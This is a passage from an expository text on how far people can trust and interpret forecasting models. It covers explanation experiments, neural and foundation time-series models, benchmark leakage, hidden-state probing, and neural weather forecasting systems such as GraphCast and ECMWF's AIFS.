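The formula gives a price of $1,050,000 for a 600-square-foot apartment with one bathroom and $1,750,000 for one with three. Few people would pay $700,000 more for a one-bedroom apartment because it had two extra bathrooms. Among ordinary apartments, an extra bathroom usually comes with other things that buyers pay for, and the formula counts their value as part of the bathroom's. Someone who can read the formula has all the information she needs to notice this mistake.

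The researchers did not predict whether people who read the formula would be better at catching the mistakes. Understanding a model might help a reader correct it, or it might make her more willing to follow it because its reasoning makes sense to her.

Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model predicted better than participants did on their own. On the two odd apartments, participants who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct the model's mistakes than those who did not.

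A second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the typical American home, gave much the same results. In the third, the participants estimated each price before seeing the model as well as afterwards. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate)

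If a participant first guesses $700,000, the model predicts $900,000 and the participant settles on $800,000, the weight on the model's prediction is 100,000/200,000, or 0.5. This weight was about the same for the readable two-feature model as for the eight-feature black box. However, participants who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. Thinking about the apartment first may have made them notice its odd layout.

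The researchers therefore suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Without the note, people who saw the coefficients were again worse at correcting the mistakes, but the note essentially eliminated the difference between the groups. Looking back at the first two experiments, they also found that people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed the model least and made the largest errors in their own estimates.

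These results are evidence against the assumption that a readable model protects its users from its failures, but they do not show that readable models are harmful in general. The mistakes came from only two apartments of one type, with three bathrooms and one bedroom, which an estate agent might have noticed immediately with or without the coefficients. Ten practice cases are also very few compared with the months an operator spends with a load forecast. The black box was only a linear regression with its coefficients hidden, and its errors are probably easier to anticipate than those of a large network.

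A program can warn users about unusual inputs even if they can't read the model. It compares each new set of inputs with the training data and alerts the user when nothing similar is there. It has to check combinations as well as single values, because a home with one bedroom and three bathrooms is unusual even though each number is ordinary by itself. In the imaginary airline strike, 200,000 passengers last month and 360,000 in the same month last year are both well within the range of the training data, but the data contain no such pair. With a warning, the airline manager would have known to distrust the network's forecast of 110,000.

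### Explanations attached to forecasts

A regression's coefficients at least show how it reaches its predictions, but someone who writes an explanation for a forecast can choose reasons that played no part in producing it.

Gönül and colleagues sort the explanations computers give into three kinds. A trace explanation describes the steps the program took to reach its result. A justification gives a theory or cause that makes the result sensible. A strategic explanation describes the program's overall plan for solving the problem. In research on expert systems, justifications were best at persuading people to accept a conclusion.

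That is a problem for anyone who hopes explanations will show how a model works, because a justification need not describe the steps the program took. The trace of the nine-weight airline network is the pair of neuron values that the manager could not use. She would much rather hear that more people are flying because fares have fallen, even though fares were not an input to the network.

In an earlier experiment, Lawrence and other researchers tested two kinds of explanation for forecasts. Some participants received a technical explanation of the method and why the forecaster had chosen it, while others were told what the forecast meant for the series. Each kind made people more willing to accept the forecasts.

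In the 2006 study, Gönül and colleagues tested how the wording of an explanation affects whether people accept a forecast. They gave 30 graphs to each of 116 business students taking a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Ankara. Each graph came with a forecast for the next period, a 95 percent range around it, and an explanation that was either short or long and either confident ("certainly") or cautious ("may have"). The students could accept the forecast and the range or change them.

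The students changed 43 percent of the forecasts and 55 percent of the ranges. Neither the length nor the confidence of the explanations made a significant difference to how often students changed the forecasts, although the researchers had expected long and confident explanations to be more persuasive. For the ranges, length and confidence had a small combined effect, and students made the smallest changes after explanations that were both long and confident. Every student received explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation is better than none.

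In one class, 47 students also rated each explanation on a scale from very misleading to very helpful. Their ratings were closely related to what they did:

| Student's rating of the explanation | Forecasts changed (%) | Average error of final forecasts (%) | Final ranges containing the true value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 54.8 | 26.6 | 71.8 |
| No real value | 41.3 | 19.8 | 80.4 |
| Helpful | 26.9 | 16.0 | 84.8 |

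Gönül and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people when they contain valuable information. The table fits that conclusion, but it would also fit if students judged the forecast first and then rated the explanation accordingly. A student who finds the forecast plausible from the graph will probably leave it alone and call the explanation helpful, while one who finds it absurd will do neither. Some students may also be more trusting than others, which would lead them to rate explanations higher and change forecasts less throughout.

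The fall in error from 26.6 to 16.0 percent does not show that good explanations improved the forecasts, either. The random noise had a standard deviation of 5 percent in half of the series and 15 percent in the other half. Even someone who knew the underlying trend exactly would miss by about 4 percent on average in the less noisy half and 12 percent in the noisier half. If students found explanations less convincing when the graph was erratic, the forecasts with "misleading" explanations would have larger errors however anyone adjusted them.

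### Reasons that did not produce the forecast

It is also hard to call any of these explanations helpful, because no real company was behind any of the graphs. Gönül and colleagues told the students that the graphs showed real share prices, but they had generated the series artificially.

In one of their examples, the price rises from 3,308 in week 22 to 4,276 in week 25, and the forecast for week 26 is 3,630, a fall of 15 percent. The explanation given is that a new government subsidy raised the price too far, so it will drop. But the forecast came from Holt's method, the version of exponential smoothing that follows a level and a trend, and it used no information about a subsidy. The method presumably forecast a fall because it gives the latest weeks only part of the weight, and so treated much of the rise as noise.

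The forecasts themselves deserved a fair amount of trust, because the researchers had built each series from random noise plus a steady trend or no trend, and Holt's method suits such series. A student who left a forecast unchanged because the subsidy story convinced her was therefore probably right to do so, but her reason was false. If the researchers had attached the same story to a bad forecast, she could not have told from the explanation that the forecast was bad.

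Craven's tree for the dollar-mark network was at least partly protected against this, because he measured its fidelity. A story about a subsidy contains no claim about the method that anyone could score this way. The only way to test it is to change the supposed reason and repeat the forecast. Removing the subsidy from the story and rerunning Holt's method would still give a forecast of 3,630.

The same test applies to language models, the networks behind chatbots, when people ask them to forecast events. A language model can produce a probability and several paragraphs of reasons, which are far easier to read than a list of weights. But the network generates the reasons too, and they may leave out whatever most affected the probability. Unlike the subsidy story, though, these reasons can influence the probability if they come before it, because a language model generates text piece by piece.

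Suppose a company asks a language model whether a competitor will raise its prices by June. The model answers 70 percent and gives the competitor's rising costs as the reason. The company can ask again after changing the background information so that costs have fallen. If the answer is still 70 percent, the rise in costs probably did not produce it. If the answer drops to 40 percent, costs did matter, but something the explanation left out may have mattered too, such as a headline in the background information about another firm's price rise. The company cannot judge from either result whether 70 percent was a good forecast. For that, it has to record many such forecasts and count how often the events given a 70 percent chance happened.

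## Forecasting competitions and large pretrained models since 2010

How much a missing or false explanation matters depends partly on how much accuracy the network adds. Networks added little on ordinary business series in 2000 and for most of the next two decades. That changed when forecasters began training one network on thousands of series instead of fitting a separate network to each.

### Networks fitted one series at a time

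Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos tested neural networks again in NN3, a competition that used monthly series from M3, and published the results in 2011. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos report in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* that NN3 compared 22 neural networks and related methods with 11 statistical ones. None of the 22 beat Theta, the simple method that had done best in M3, and only one beat exponential smoothing with a damped trend, which flattens out the further ahead it forecasts. Still, there had been some progress, since four networks beat the automatic one that Balkin and Ord had entered in M3.

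Researchers found it hard to learn from the wider literature. Kourentzes and Crone (2010), in *Advances in forecasting with artificial neural networks*, surveyed 126 papers and found that about 80 percent did not report how the data had been prepared. Only eight used artificial series, whose true pattern is known. With real series, researchers often could not tell why a network had succeeded or failed.

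In 2018 Makridakis and colleagues compared ten machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones on 1,045 monthly series from M3, withholding the last 18 months of each. They had read an article that claimed very accurate stock market forecasts, and its authors had not answered their requests for the information needed to check it. Their main measure, sMAPE, is a variant of MAPE that divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

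For forecasts one month ahead, a standard one-layer network had an average sMAPE of 8.39 percent, compared with 7.19 percent for an automatic Box-Jenkins program. The six most accurate methods were all statistical. Half of the machine-learning methods did worse than a forecast that repeats the latest month's value after adjusting for the season.

Overfitting is a likely reason. The network fitted the past better than the Box-Jenkins model, with an error of 2.11 percent against 2.59. Makridakis and colleagues tried up to five inputs, and with five their rule for sizing the network gave 11 hidden neurons and 78 weights. The shortest series left 63 months for fitting, and the first five of those served only as inputs, so a network could have 78 weights but only 58 observations to fit them to.

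The data preparation did not bias the comparison against networks. Makridakis and colleagues chose the method that gave the standard network its best results on the withheld months, which should have helped it. They also tried giving the network one output for each future month, as Tang and Fishwick had suggested in the 1990s, but the resulting forecasts were less accurate than those made by feeding earlier forecasts back in as inputs.

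They complained about opacity as well as accuracy, writing that practitioners need to know how forecasts are produced and how to adjust them, and cannot accept numbers from a black box. They also thought that machine learning had neglected the ranges around forecasts, whose absence Faraway and Chatfield had noted in 1998. But they allowed that networks might do better on longer or more non-linear series.

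### M4 and the shared network

Makridakis and colleagues had already started the M4 competition, with 100,000 series. The winner was Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, who combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent network. In simplified form, his forecast is

forecast = level × seasonal factor × network's multiplier

Exponential smoothing estimates the level and the seasonal factor, and the network calculates a multiplier from recent values of the series with both removed. If the airline's level is 450,000 passengers, the factor for January is 0.90 and the network's multiplier is 1.02, the forecast is 450,000 × 0.90 × 1.02, or about 413,000. With a multiplier of 1 it would be 405,000, so the manager knows that the network added about 8,000 passengers but doesn't know why it added them.

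Smyl's average sMAPE was 11.4 percent. The organisers' benchmark, an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, scored 12.6 percent, so his error was a little over 9 percent lower. The runner-up used machine learning to set the weights in a combination of mostly statistical forecasts, much as Foster, Collopy and Ungar had done in 1992. Both entries gave 95 percent ranges that contained close to 95 percent of the true values.

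Six entries relied on machine learning alone. None of them beat the benchmark, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted forecast of no change. Judging by those six entries alone, nothing had changed since NN3.

In Smyl's model, each series had its own smoothing parameters, but many series shared the network's weights. Sharing helps partly because it provides more data for training the network. If a company has 60 months of sales for each of 1,000 products, a network with 600 weights trained on all of them has 60,000 observations, or 100 per weight. The same network trained on one product would have 60 observations, or one for every ten weights.

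Training one network on many products also makes it less likely to learn from one-off events. Suppose a rival's factory burned down one March and sales of one product doubled. A network fitted only to that product can reduce its training error by learning, falsely, that sales rise every March. In a network fitted to all 1,000 products, the same weights would make the forecasts for the other 999 worse. A pattern common to many products, such as how quickly a surge in sales fades, appears often enough for the network to learn it.

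This works only if the program first puts the series on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its own level, as Smyl's did. Otherwise a product that sells 50,000 a month would dominate one that sells 50. The 60,000 observations also contain less information than 60,000 independent ones would, because a recession affects every product at once. A product that behaves unlike all the others may still need its own model.

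Pooling also works without a neural network. The leading entries in the 2020 M5 competition, which used Walmart sales data, relied on boosted decision trees. This method adds many small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. A forecast that sums hundreds of trees is no easier to interpret than one from a neural network.

### N-BEATS and its two curves

In 2019 Boris Oreshkin and colleagues published N-BEATS, a neural network that used no exponential smoothing, and reported an error about 3 percent lower than Smyl's on the M4 series. They designed it after the correct values for M4 were public, so the result is weaker evidence than winning the competition would have been. It still suggests that the six failed entries had not shown the limits of neural networks.

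N-BEATS consists of blocks of layers. Each block produces a forecast and a reconstruction of the part of the past data it has accounted for. The network subtracts this reconstruction from the block's input, passes the remainder to the next block, and adds up all the blocks' forecasts.

In one version, meant to be readable, some blocks can produce only a smooth trend, such as a + bt + ct², where t is time, and the others only sums of regular waves, which represent the seasonal pattern. The user sees a trend curve and a seasonal curve for the coming months, and the forecast is their sum. If the trend curve gives 440,000 passengers for a month and the seasonal curve gives −30,000, the forecast is 410,000. This version was almost as accurate as the one without these limits.

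The curves add up exactly to the forecast, so the display always matches the network's output, unlike Craven's tree. A planner who thinks the trend is too steep can also replace it and keep the seasonal curve, which partly answers the complaint that experts cannot use what they know. But the display does not show which past values led the network to produce that trend.

The division into trend and season is partly arbitrary too. Both parts of the formula include a constant, so the network could move 10,000 passengers from one curve to the other without changing any forecast. The waves also have to complete a whole number of cycles within the forecast period. For M4's monthly series that period was 18 months, so no wave has a cycle of exactly a year, and the network has to approximate a yearly pattern by combining other waves. The curves accurately show the arithmetic behind the forecast,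 but they may not accurately describe air travel.

### Variable weights in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

Bryan Lim and colleagues published the Temporal Fusion Transformer in 2019. It forecasts from many kinds of input, such as prices, promotions and holidays, and gives each input a weight at each point in time. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A shopkeeper who saw a weight of 0.7 for price and 0.3 for promotions might conclude that price mattered more than twice as much as promotions.

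The weights are part of the calculation, but an input with a larger weight does not always contribute more. The network first converts each input into a list of numbers and then multiplies that list by the input's weight. To simplify, suppose each list holds a single number, 1 for price and 10 for promotions, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Price then contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and promotions contribute 0.3 × 10 = 3. Later layers can change the balance again.

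Lim and colleagues illustrated the weights on real data, including retail sales, where the inputs with large weights looked sensible. This is weak evidence that the weights show which inputs drive the forecasts, because people readily accept sensible-looking reasons that are false. A better test is to change one input at a time and see whether the forecasts change most for inputs with large weights. Until someone has done this for a particular trained network, its weights are better treated as hints about what to examine.

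### Forecasting a series without fitting

Time-series foundation models extend pooling. Each is a large network that its developer has already trained on a huge collection of series, and it can forecast a new series without further fitting. The user supplies only the history of that series. Well-known families include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

The original Chronos forecasts a series much as a language model predicts the next word. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) describes how the program rescales the series and replaces each value with the number of the bin it falls into, out of 4,096. A simplified version would divide 400, 420 and 440 by their average to get 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05, then assign each result to a bin. The network gives each bin a probability of coming next. The program draws a bin at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the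 history and repeats. Many such runs give a range of possible futures.

*TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes the latest version of Google's TimesFM model, released in August 2026. It has 330 million weights, and its training data contained more than a trillion time points. It divides each series into patches of 32 values, so the 132 months of airline training data would fill just over four patches. Earlier versions forecast one patch at a time and used each forecast as an input for the next, which let errors build up. TimesFM-3 forecasts the whole period at once and gives nine quantiles for each future value. The true value should fall below the lowest quantile 10 percent of the time and below the highest 90 percent of the time.

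The user can also enter things she knows about the future, such as planned promotions. In Google's example, past sales rose during promotions, so the model adds about 20 percent to its forecast for each planned promotion day. The planner from the first section, who knew that a new route would open in January, could enter the opening date in the same way, but this would help only if the history contained similar openings.

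Foundation models have largely removed the need to choose lags, hidden neurons and starting weights, which brings forecasting closer to what promoters of neural networks promised in 1993. Users still have to judge whether to trust a forecast, and to do that they need to know how these models compare with simple methods.

### The standing of simple methods

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) present *fev-bench*, a public benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks from areas such as energy, retail and health. They report a skill score, which is the average percentage by which a method reduces the error of the seasonal naive forecast. That forecast repeats last season's values, so the forecast for January is last January's figure. They average across tasks by taking the geometric mean of the ratios of the method's error to the naive error. If a method's error is 0.5 times the naive error on one task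 and 0.8 times on another, the mean ratio is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63, and the skill score is 37 percent.

The table below shows some of their results. "Range" refers to a score for forecasts of several quantiles.

| Method | Skill, single forecast (%) | Skill, range (%) | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5 | 47.3 | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2 | 42.2 | 1.9 |
| TiRex | 30.0 | 42.6 | 0.2 |
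| Moirai-2.0 | 27.2 | 39.3 | 0.4 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 23.7 | 23.0 | 29.5 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 20.5 | 32.2 | 828.8 |
| Combination of statistical methods | 16.4 | 20.7 | 146.9 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The first four are foundation models. By the single-forecast scores, Chronos-2's error is about 23 percent lower than that of the statistical combination (0.645/0.836 = 0.77). This is more than twice Smyl's margin over his benchmark in M4, though the series and the benchmarks differ. The foundation models are also much faster, because the other methods must be fitted to each task.

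Some of that gap arises because Chronos-2 can use extra inputs, such as promotions and prices, that the statistical methods cannot. Such inputs are available in 46 of the tasks. TiRex forecasts each series only from its own past, yet its error is about 16 percent lower than the combination's. The combination crashed or ran out of time on four tasks, for which Shchur and colleagues gave it the seasonal naive score, so the table may slightly understate its accuracy.

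Shchur and several colleagues also built Chronos, and developers may unintentionally choose tasks that suit their own model. But rival models also clearly beat the statistical combination. Jain and Sen now claim that TimesFM-3 ranks first among foundation models on fev-bench and two other benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and TIME. IBM Research also claims first places on GIFT-Eval, in categories limited to models that meet conditions such as no data leakage.

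On this evidence, a planner who uses only exponential smoothing now loses accuracy on average, which was not true in 2000. She may lose nothing on her own series, because an average over 100 tasks hides the tasks on which a simple method is more accurate. The size of the average loss also depends on whether the benchmark tested the models fairly.

### Test series in the training data

A statistical model fitted to the airline data up to 1959 forecasts 1960 without using the 1960 figures. Nobody can be sure of this for a foundation model, since the airline series has been in textbooks and free software for decades. If such a model forecasts 1960 accurately, the reason may be that its training data included the 1960 figures.

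Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, identified 401 datasets used for 22 models. Only 6 percent, or about 24, had never been used to train any of them. Some developers train on datasets that others use for testing, and the same data often circulate under different names. One set of electricity readings is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third.

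Removing the test series from the training data does not fully solve the problem, because other series from the same period can reveal what happened. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast metro traffic in Madrid. They trained one model on bus, road and train traffic up to the start of the test period, and another on the same series through the end of that period. Neither model was trained on metro data. The first model's metro forecasts had an average error of 439 and the second's 248, which is 43 percent lower. A real forecaster could not get this improvement, because she would not have bus, road and train data from the period she was forecasting.

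All of the training series in Madrid were closely related to the metro, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a case with fewer related series. They trained a small network on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and asked it to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. In one version the seven indices stopped before the pandemic, and in the other they continued through it. Up to the start of May, the version with the later data had an average error of about 190, against 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten runs. After that the two were equally accurate. The effect is modest and comes from only ten runs on a single crash, but the advantage appeared only when the other indices would have been informative.

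Shchur and colleagues ask developers to report which test datasets they trained on. They then replace a model's results on tasks that use those datasets with the scores of an older Chronos model. Moirai-2.0's developers reported such overlap for 28 percent of the tasks, so that share of the results behind its row in the table comes from the Chronos model. When Shchur and colleagues instead dropped the ten tasks with reported overlap for any of the remaining models, the ranking of those models did not change.

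That is reassuring about direct copying, provided the developers' reports are complete. The rule does not cover the kind of leakage in the Madrid experiment, and nobody knows how much of the foundation models' 13 to 23 percent advantage comes from it. Meyer and colleagues want benchmarks to use only observations made after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. Shchur and colleagues reply that developers would have to wait months for results. A company that forecasts its own sales has to wait for the results anyway, and if it records each forecast before the month begins, neither kind of leakage can inflate the model's measured accuracy.

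Selective testing also remains a danger. Meyer and colleagues cite a study by Roque and others in which 46 percent of the models could each have appeared best if someone had picked four suitable test sets.

### Looking for a trend inside the network

Researchers study a large network's hidden states, the numbers that one layer passes to the next for a particular input, rather than trying to read 330 million weights. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) fed flat series and regular waves to two foundation models, one of them Chronos, and calculated the difference between the typical hidden states for the two kinds of series. When they added this difference to the hidden states as the models processed a flat series, the output began to rise and fall in waves.

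This shows that changing the hidden state in that direction can produce a wave, but not that the models use the same direction when they forecast an ordinary seasonal series.

Mishra investigated which parts of Chronos's hidden state its forecasts depend on. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that encodes each hidden state using a few of 8,192 features and then reconstructs the state from them. He set one feature at a time to zero, passed the reconstruction back to Chronos and measured the forecast error on electricity-transformer data. The error rose in all 392 trials, and Mishra concluded that every feature he tested matters to the forecasts.

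Mishra's own figures give reason for doubt. In the largest set of trials, which removed 200 different features one at a time from the final layer of the encoder (the part of Chronos that processes the history), the error rose by 2.37 on average and never by more than 2.44. It would be strange for 200 features to be almost equally important. A simpler explanation is that the reconstruction is imperfect and causes nearly all of the increase, whichever feature is removed. Mishra does not describe a control trial that used the reconstruction with no features removed. When he removed up to 200 features together from that layer, the error hardly changed, which fits the simpler explanation.

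The results from a middle layer are more convincing. The median rise there was 1.26 and the largest was 38.61, and a constant reconstruction error cannot explain that difference. Many of the features he could label in that layer responded to sudden upward shifts in a series. But he could label only 17 percent of the features overall, and the labels come from correlations on artificial data.

In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a pattern that researchers can find in a model's hidden state also governs its forecast. They tested nine foundation models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, mostly on artificial series with known patterns. They generated pairs of histories that had the same random noise and differed in only one way, such as a slightly steeper trend. The difference between the two true futures is how much the forecast should change.

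Suppose one history rises by 1.0 a month and the other by 1.1. The gap between the two futures should widen by 0.1 a month. If the gap between a model's two forecasts widens by only 0.05, its response is 0.5, and if the gap shrinks by 0.05, its response is −0.5. Yang and colleagues also fitted a linear formula to estimate the slope from the hidden state, and compared its accuracy with that of a reference method that was told the form of the series. These are some of their results for trends, and 1 is the ideal score in both columns:

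| Model | Slope readable from hidden state | Response of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |

The slope can be recovered almost perfectly from Timer-XL's hidden state with a linear formula, yet a steeper history makes the model's forecasts less steep. TimesFM-3 responds almost exactly as it should, although the slope can hardly be recovered from its hidden state in the same way. Across seven kinds of pattern and all nine models, the median response was 0.46. When the researchers changed the frequency of a wave, the best model reached only 0.64.

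Yang and colleagues then calculated the change in the hidden state needed to produce the correct forecast and applied it directly. The median response rose to 1.00. The later layers can therefore produce the correct forecast, but changing the history moves the hidden state in a direction almost unrelated to the one needed. This method cannot repair real forecasts because it uses the correct answer to calculate the change. When the researchers instead predicted the change from the original hidden state, the median response was only 0.58.

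These results mean that an accurate reading of a network's hidden state may not explain its forecast. For example, a program could correctly read an upward trend of 2 percent a month from inside Timer-XL and display it beside a forecast that does not follow that trend. A manager who took the trend as the reason for the forecast would be mistaken.

She can run a similar test herself without looking inside the network. She adds 1 to the first month of her sales history, 2 to the second and so on up to 60 in the last month, then runs both forecasts again. The new forecasts should be higher by about 61, 62 and 63. If they are all higher by 60, the model has adjusted to the higher level but has not continued the trend. She needs to use her own data because results vary from series to series. When Yang and colleagues added trends to real series, the models' overall response was negative on readings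 from an electricity transformer but reached 0.89 on electricity consumption.

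## Neural weather forecasting: high accuracy and unread reasons

Neural networks now forecast much of the weather more accurately than the physical equations that forecasters have used for decades. Those equations express laws, such as the one that relates wind to differences in air pressure, that scientists have tested in many other settings. A forecaster who replaces the equations with a network gives up reasons that she could have checked. The black-box objection ought therefore to have more force here than it had for monthly sales, where the choice was between two ways of extending past patterns, a neural network and exponential smoothing.

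The physical method is not fully readable either. The leading physical model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Nobody could follow all the calculations behind one of its forecasts, and it approximates processes too small for its grid, such as thunderclouds, with formulas that its developers keep revising. But a meteorologist can describe what each formula does, and the equations of motion apply just as well in record-breaking weather.

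A neural weather model outputs maps of pressure, wind and humidity for the whole globe. A meteorologist can use these maps to explain that rain is coming because a front is pushing moist air upwards. Her explanation may be sound, but it is based on the model's output and does not show how the network predicted the front.

### Learning from reconstructed weather

Nobody measures the whole atmosphere at once, so ECMWF estimates its state by combining observations with a short forecast from its physical model. The result is called an analysis. A reanalysis repeats this for past decades with a single version of the model. According to ECMWF, the vast majority of neural weather models depend on its reanalysis, ERA5, and on its daily analyses. These neural models are therefore trained on data produced partly by the physical model they compete with.

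Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, described one of the best-known early networks, which they built at Google DeepMind and published in the journal *Science* in 2023. Training it involves four steps:

1. The program gives the network two states of the atmosphere from ERA5, six hours apart, for example midnight and 6 a.m. on a day in 1985.
2. The network calculates how much each value will change by noon.
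3. The program compares the result with ERA5's values for noon and squares the errors.
4. Back-propagation shows how to shift the weights to reduce the errors, and the program moves on to another date.

In a real forecast, the network uses its own values for noon, together with those for 6 a.m., to calculate the values for 6 p.m. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. Faraway and Chatfield's airline networks did worst when they used their own forecasts as inputs. During training, Lam and colleagues scored the network on one step at first and later on as many as twelve in a row, or three days, so that the fitting also reduced errors that build up from step to step.

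Each weather state has 227 values at each of 1,038,240 grid points, or about 236 million numbers. The training data, from 1979 to 2017, contain about 57,000 states. The network, which has 36.7 million weights, condenses the grid onto a mesh of 40,962 points, updates every point 16 times from the points linked to it, and converts the result back to the grid. Because the same weights apply all over the mesh, a storm in the Pacific helps to fit the weights that will forecast a storm in the Atlantic, much as one product's sales help to forecast another's in a pooled model.

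### GraphCast's scores and the reward for blur

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, on the weather of 2018. They tested 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 times up to ten days ahead, and GraphCast had the smaller error in 90.3 percent of these 1,380 comparisons. HRES was more accurate mostly in the stratosphere, which had the least weight in GraphCast's training score. GraphCast also forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones significantly better than HRES from 18 hours to almost five days ahead, without being trained specifically for that task. Lam and colleagues left rain out of the test because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases.

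Scoring forecasts by squared error favours a kind of forecast that few people would want. Suppose a storm will bring 20 millimetres of rain to one of two towns, with equal chances, and none to the other. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and otherwise misses by 20 in both, so its squared errors total 0 or 800, an average of 400. A forecast of 10 millimetres for each town always misses by 10 in both, for a total of 200. The second forecast has half the average squared error, even though it describes weather that cannot happen.

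Networks trained to minimize squared error blur their forecasts in this way, more so at longer range, but HRES does not. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that minimized its error. GraphCast still had the lower error in 88.0 percent of the comparisons, so blur explains only a little of its advantage.

### The AIFS in daily use

ECMWF's own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), also forecasts in six-hour steps. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe two stages of training. The network first learns to forecast a single step from ERA5, and is then fine-tuned on ECMWF's own analyses from 2016 to 2022 to forecast up to three days ahead.

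ECMWF (2025) announced gains of up to 20 percent over physical models and a thousandfold reduction in the energy needed for each forecast. The 20 percent figure is for the best results, and the average gain is smaller. ECMWF was evaluating its own network, but it also builds the physical model, so it had less reason to overstate the network's performance than a company selling one. The network used a coarser grid than the physical model, with points 28 kilometres apart instead of 9.

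| Date | Change to the AIFS |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | First version in operation, giving a single forecast |
| 1 July 2025 | Ensemble version in operation, giving 51 forecasts |
| 27 August 2025 | Single version 1.1, which corrects a problem with rain |
| 12 May 2026 | Version 2 of both |
| 4 December 2026 | ECMWF announces experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead |

An ensemble is a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. As ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains, its developers trained the ensemble version on a different score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

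CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ × average |x − x′|

Here y is what happened, x is a forecast in the set, and the second average covers all pairs of forecasts x and x′, including each forecast paired with itself. A lower score is better. In the two-town example, a set with forecasts of 0 and 20 millimetres for one town scores 10 − 5 = 5 whether or not it rains there. A set with two blurred forecasts of 10 millimetres scores 10 − 0 = 10. The score therefore favours a set of distinct, possible outcomes over a blur.

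The physical model still runs alongside the network. When the AIFS ensemble went into operation, ECMWF called the physical ensemble indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). By then the network had new tasks, including forecasting wave height. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its wave-height errors were about 10 percent smaller than the physical model's.

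In a presentation to users that year, ECMWF (2026) compared the network's gain in accuracy to ten years of research and development. It also acknowledged that the AIFS has a "hard dependency" on the physical model's analysis and cannot start without it. ECMWF provisionally scheduled version 3 for the last quarter of 2026.

### Faults behind good scores

Moldovan and colleagues found that the version of the AIFS before the operational one often forecast negative rain. It also forecast more convective rain, the kind that falls from thunderclouds, than total rain, as if a shop had sold more red shirts than shirts. They corrected both faults by adding a last step to the network:

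total rain = max(0, r)

convective rain = total rain × c, with c limited to between 0 and 1

Here r and c are the network's raw outputs. If r is −0.3 millimetres, the forecast is zero. If r is 5 millimetres and c is 1.4, the limit reduces c to 1 and the convective rain from 7 millimetres to 5. The change also made rain forecasts more accurate, probably because the network could now output any negative number on a dry day instead of having to output exactly zero. Like Hoadley's limits on credit scores, these limits put expert knowledge into a model whose weights nobody reads. But Moldovan and colleagues did not make the network conserve mass or energy.

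Scores on withheld weather did not expose every fault. According to Clare and colleagues, version 1.1 did not properly form the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and its vertical winds were too strong at the top of the atmosphere. For months, a network with the wrong circulation had outscored the physical model on many measures, and developers found the fault only by looking for the circulation itself. Version 2 corrected the circulation, but this did not directly improve the verification scores.

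In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that the single forecast of AIFS version 2 is less smooth than that of version 1.1 and has a slightly larger squared error. They consider the newer forecast more useful despite the larger error.

### A better analysis and worse forecasts

The upgrade of May 2026 gave the physical model more accurate starting data, called the analysis, and its forecasts improved as expected. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, started five networks from the new analysis for two months of early 2026. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet did about as well as before, but GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the AIFS got worse. Clare and colleagues found that the AIFS's errors in temperature two metres above the ground grew by up to 20 percent.

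The three networks that got worse had all been fine-tuned, which makes forecasts more accurate but also fits the network to the peculiarities of particular analyses. Suppose the old analyses showed the air over sea ice at −20 °C in certain conditions, and a better treatment of snow on the ice gives −25 °C. A network fitted to the old analyses may pull the temperature back towards −20 °C within a few steps and undo the correction. A physical model avoids this problem because its developers change the equations for snow in the analysis and the forecast together.

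Some of the measured loss arises because ECMWF scored many of the forecasts against the analysis, which had itself changed. Chantry and colleagues say the losses are less evident when the forecasts are scored against observations.

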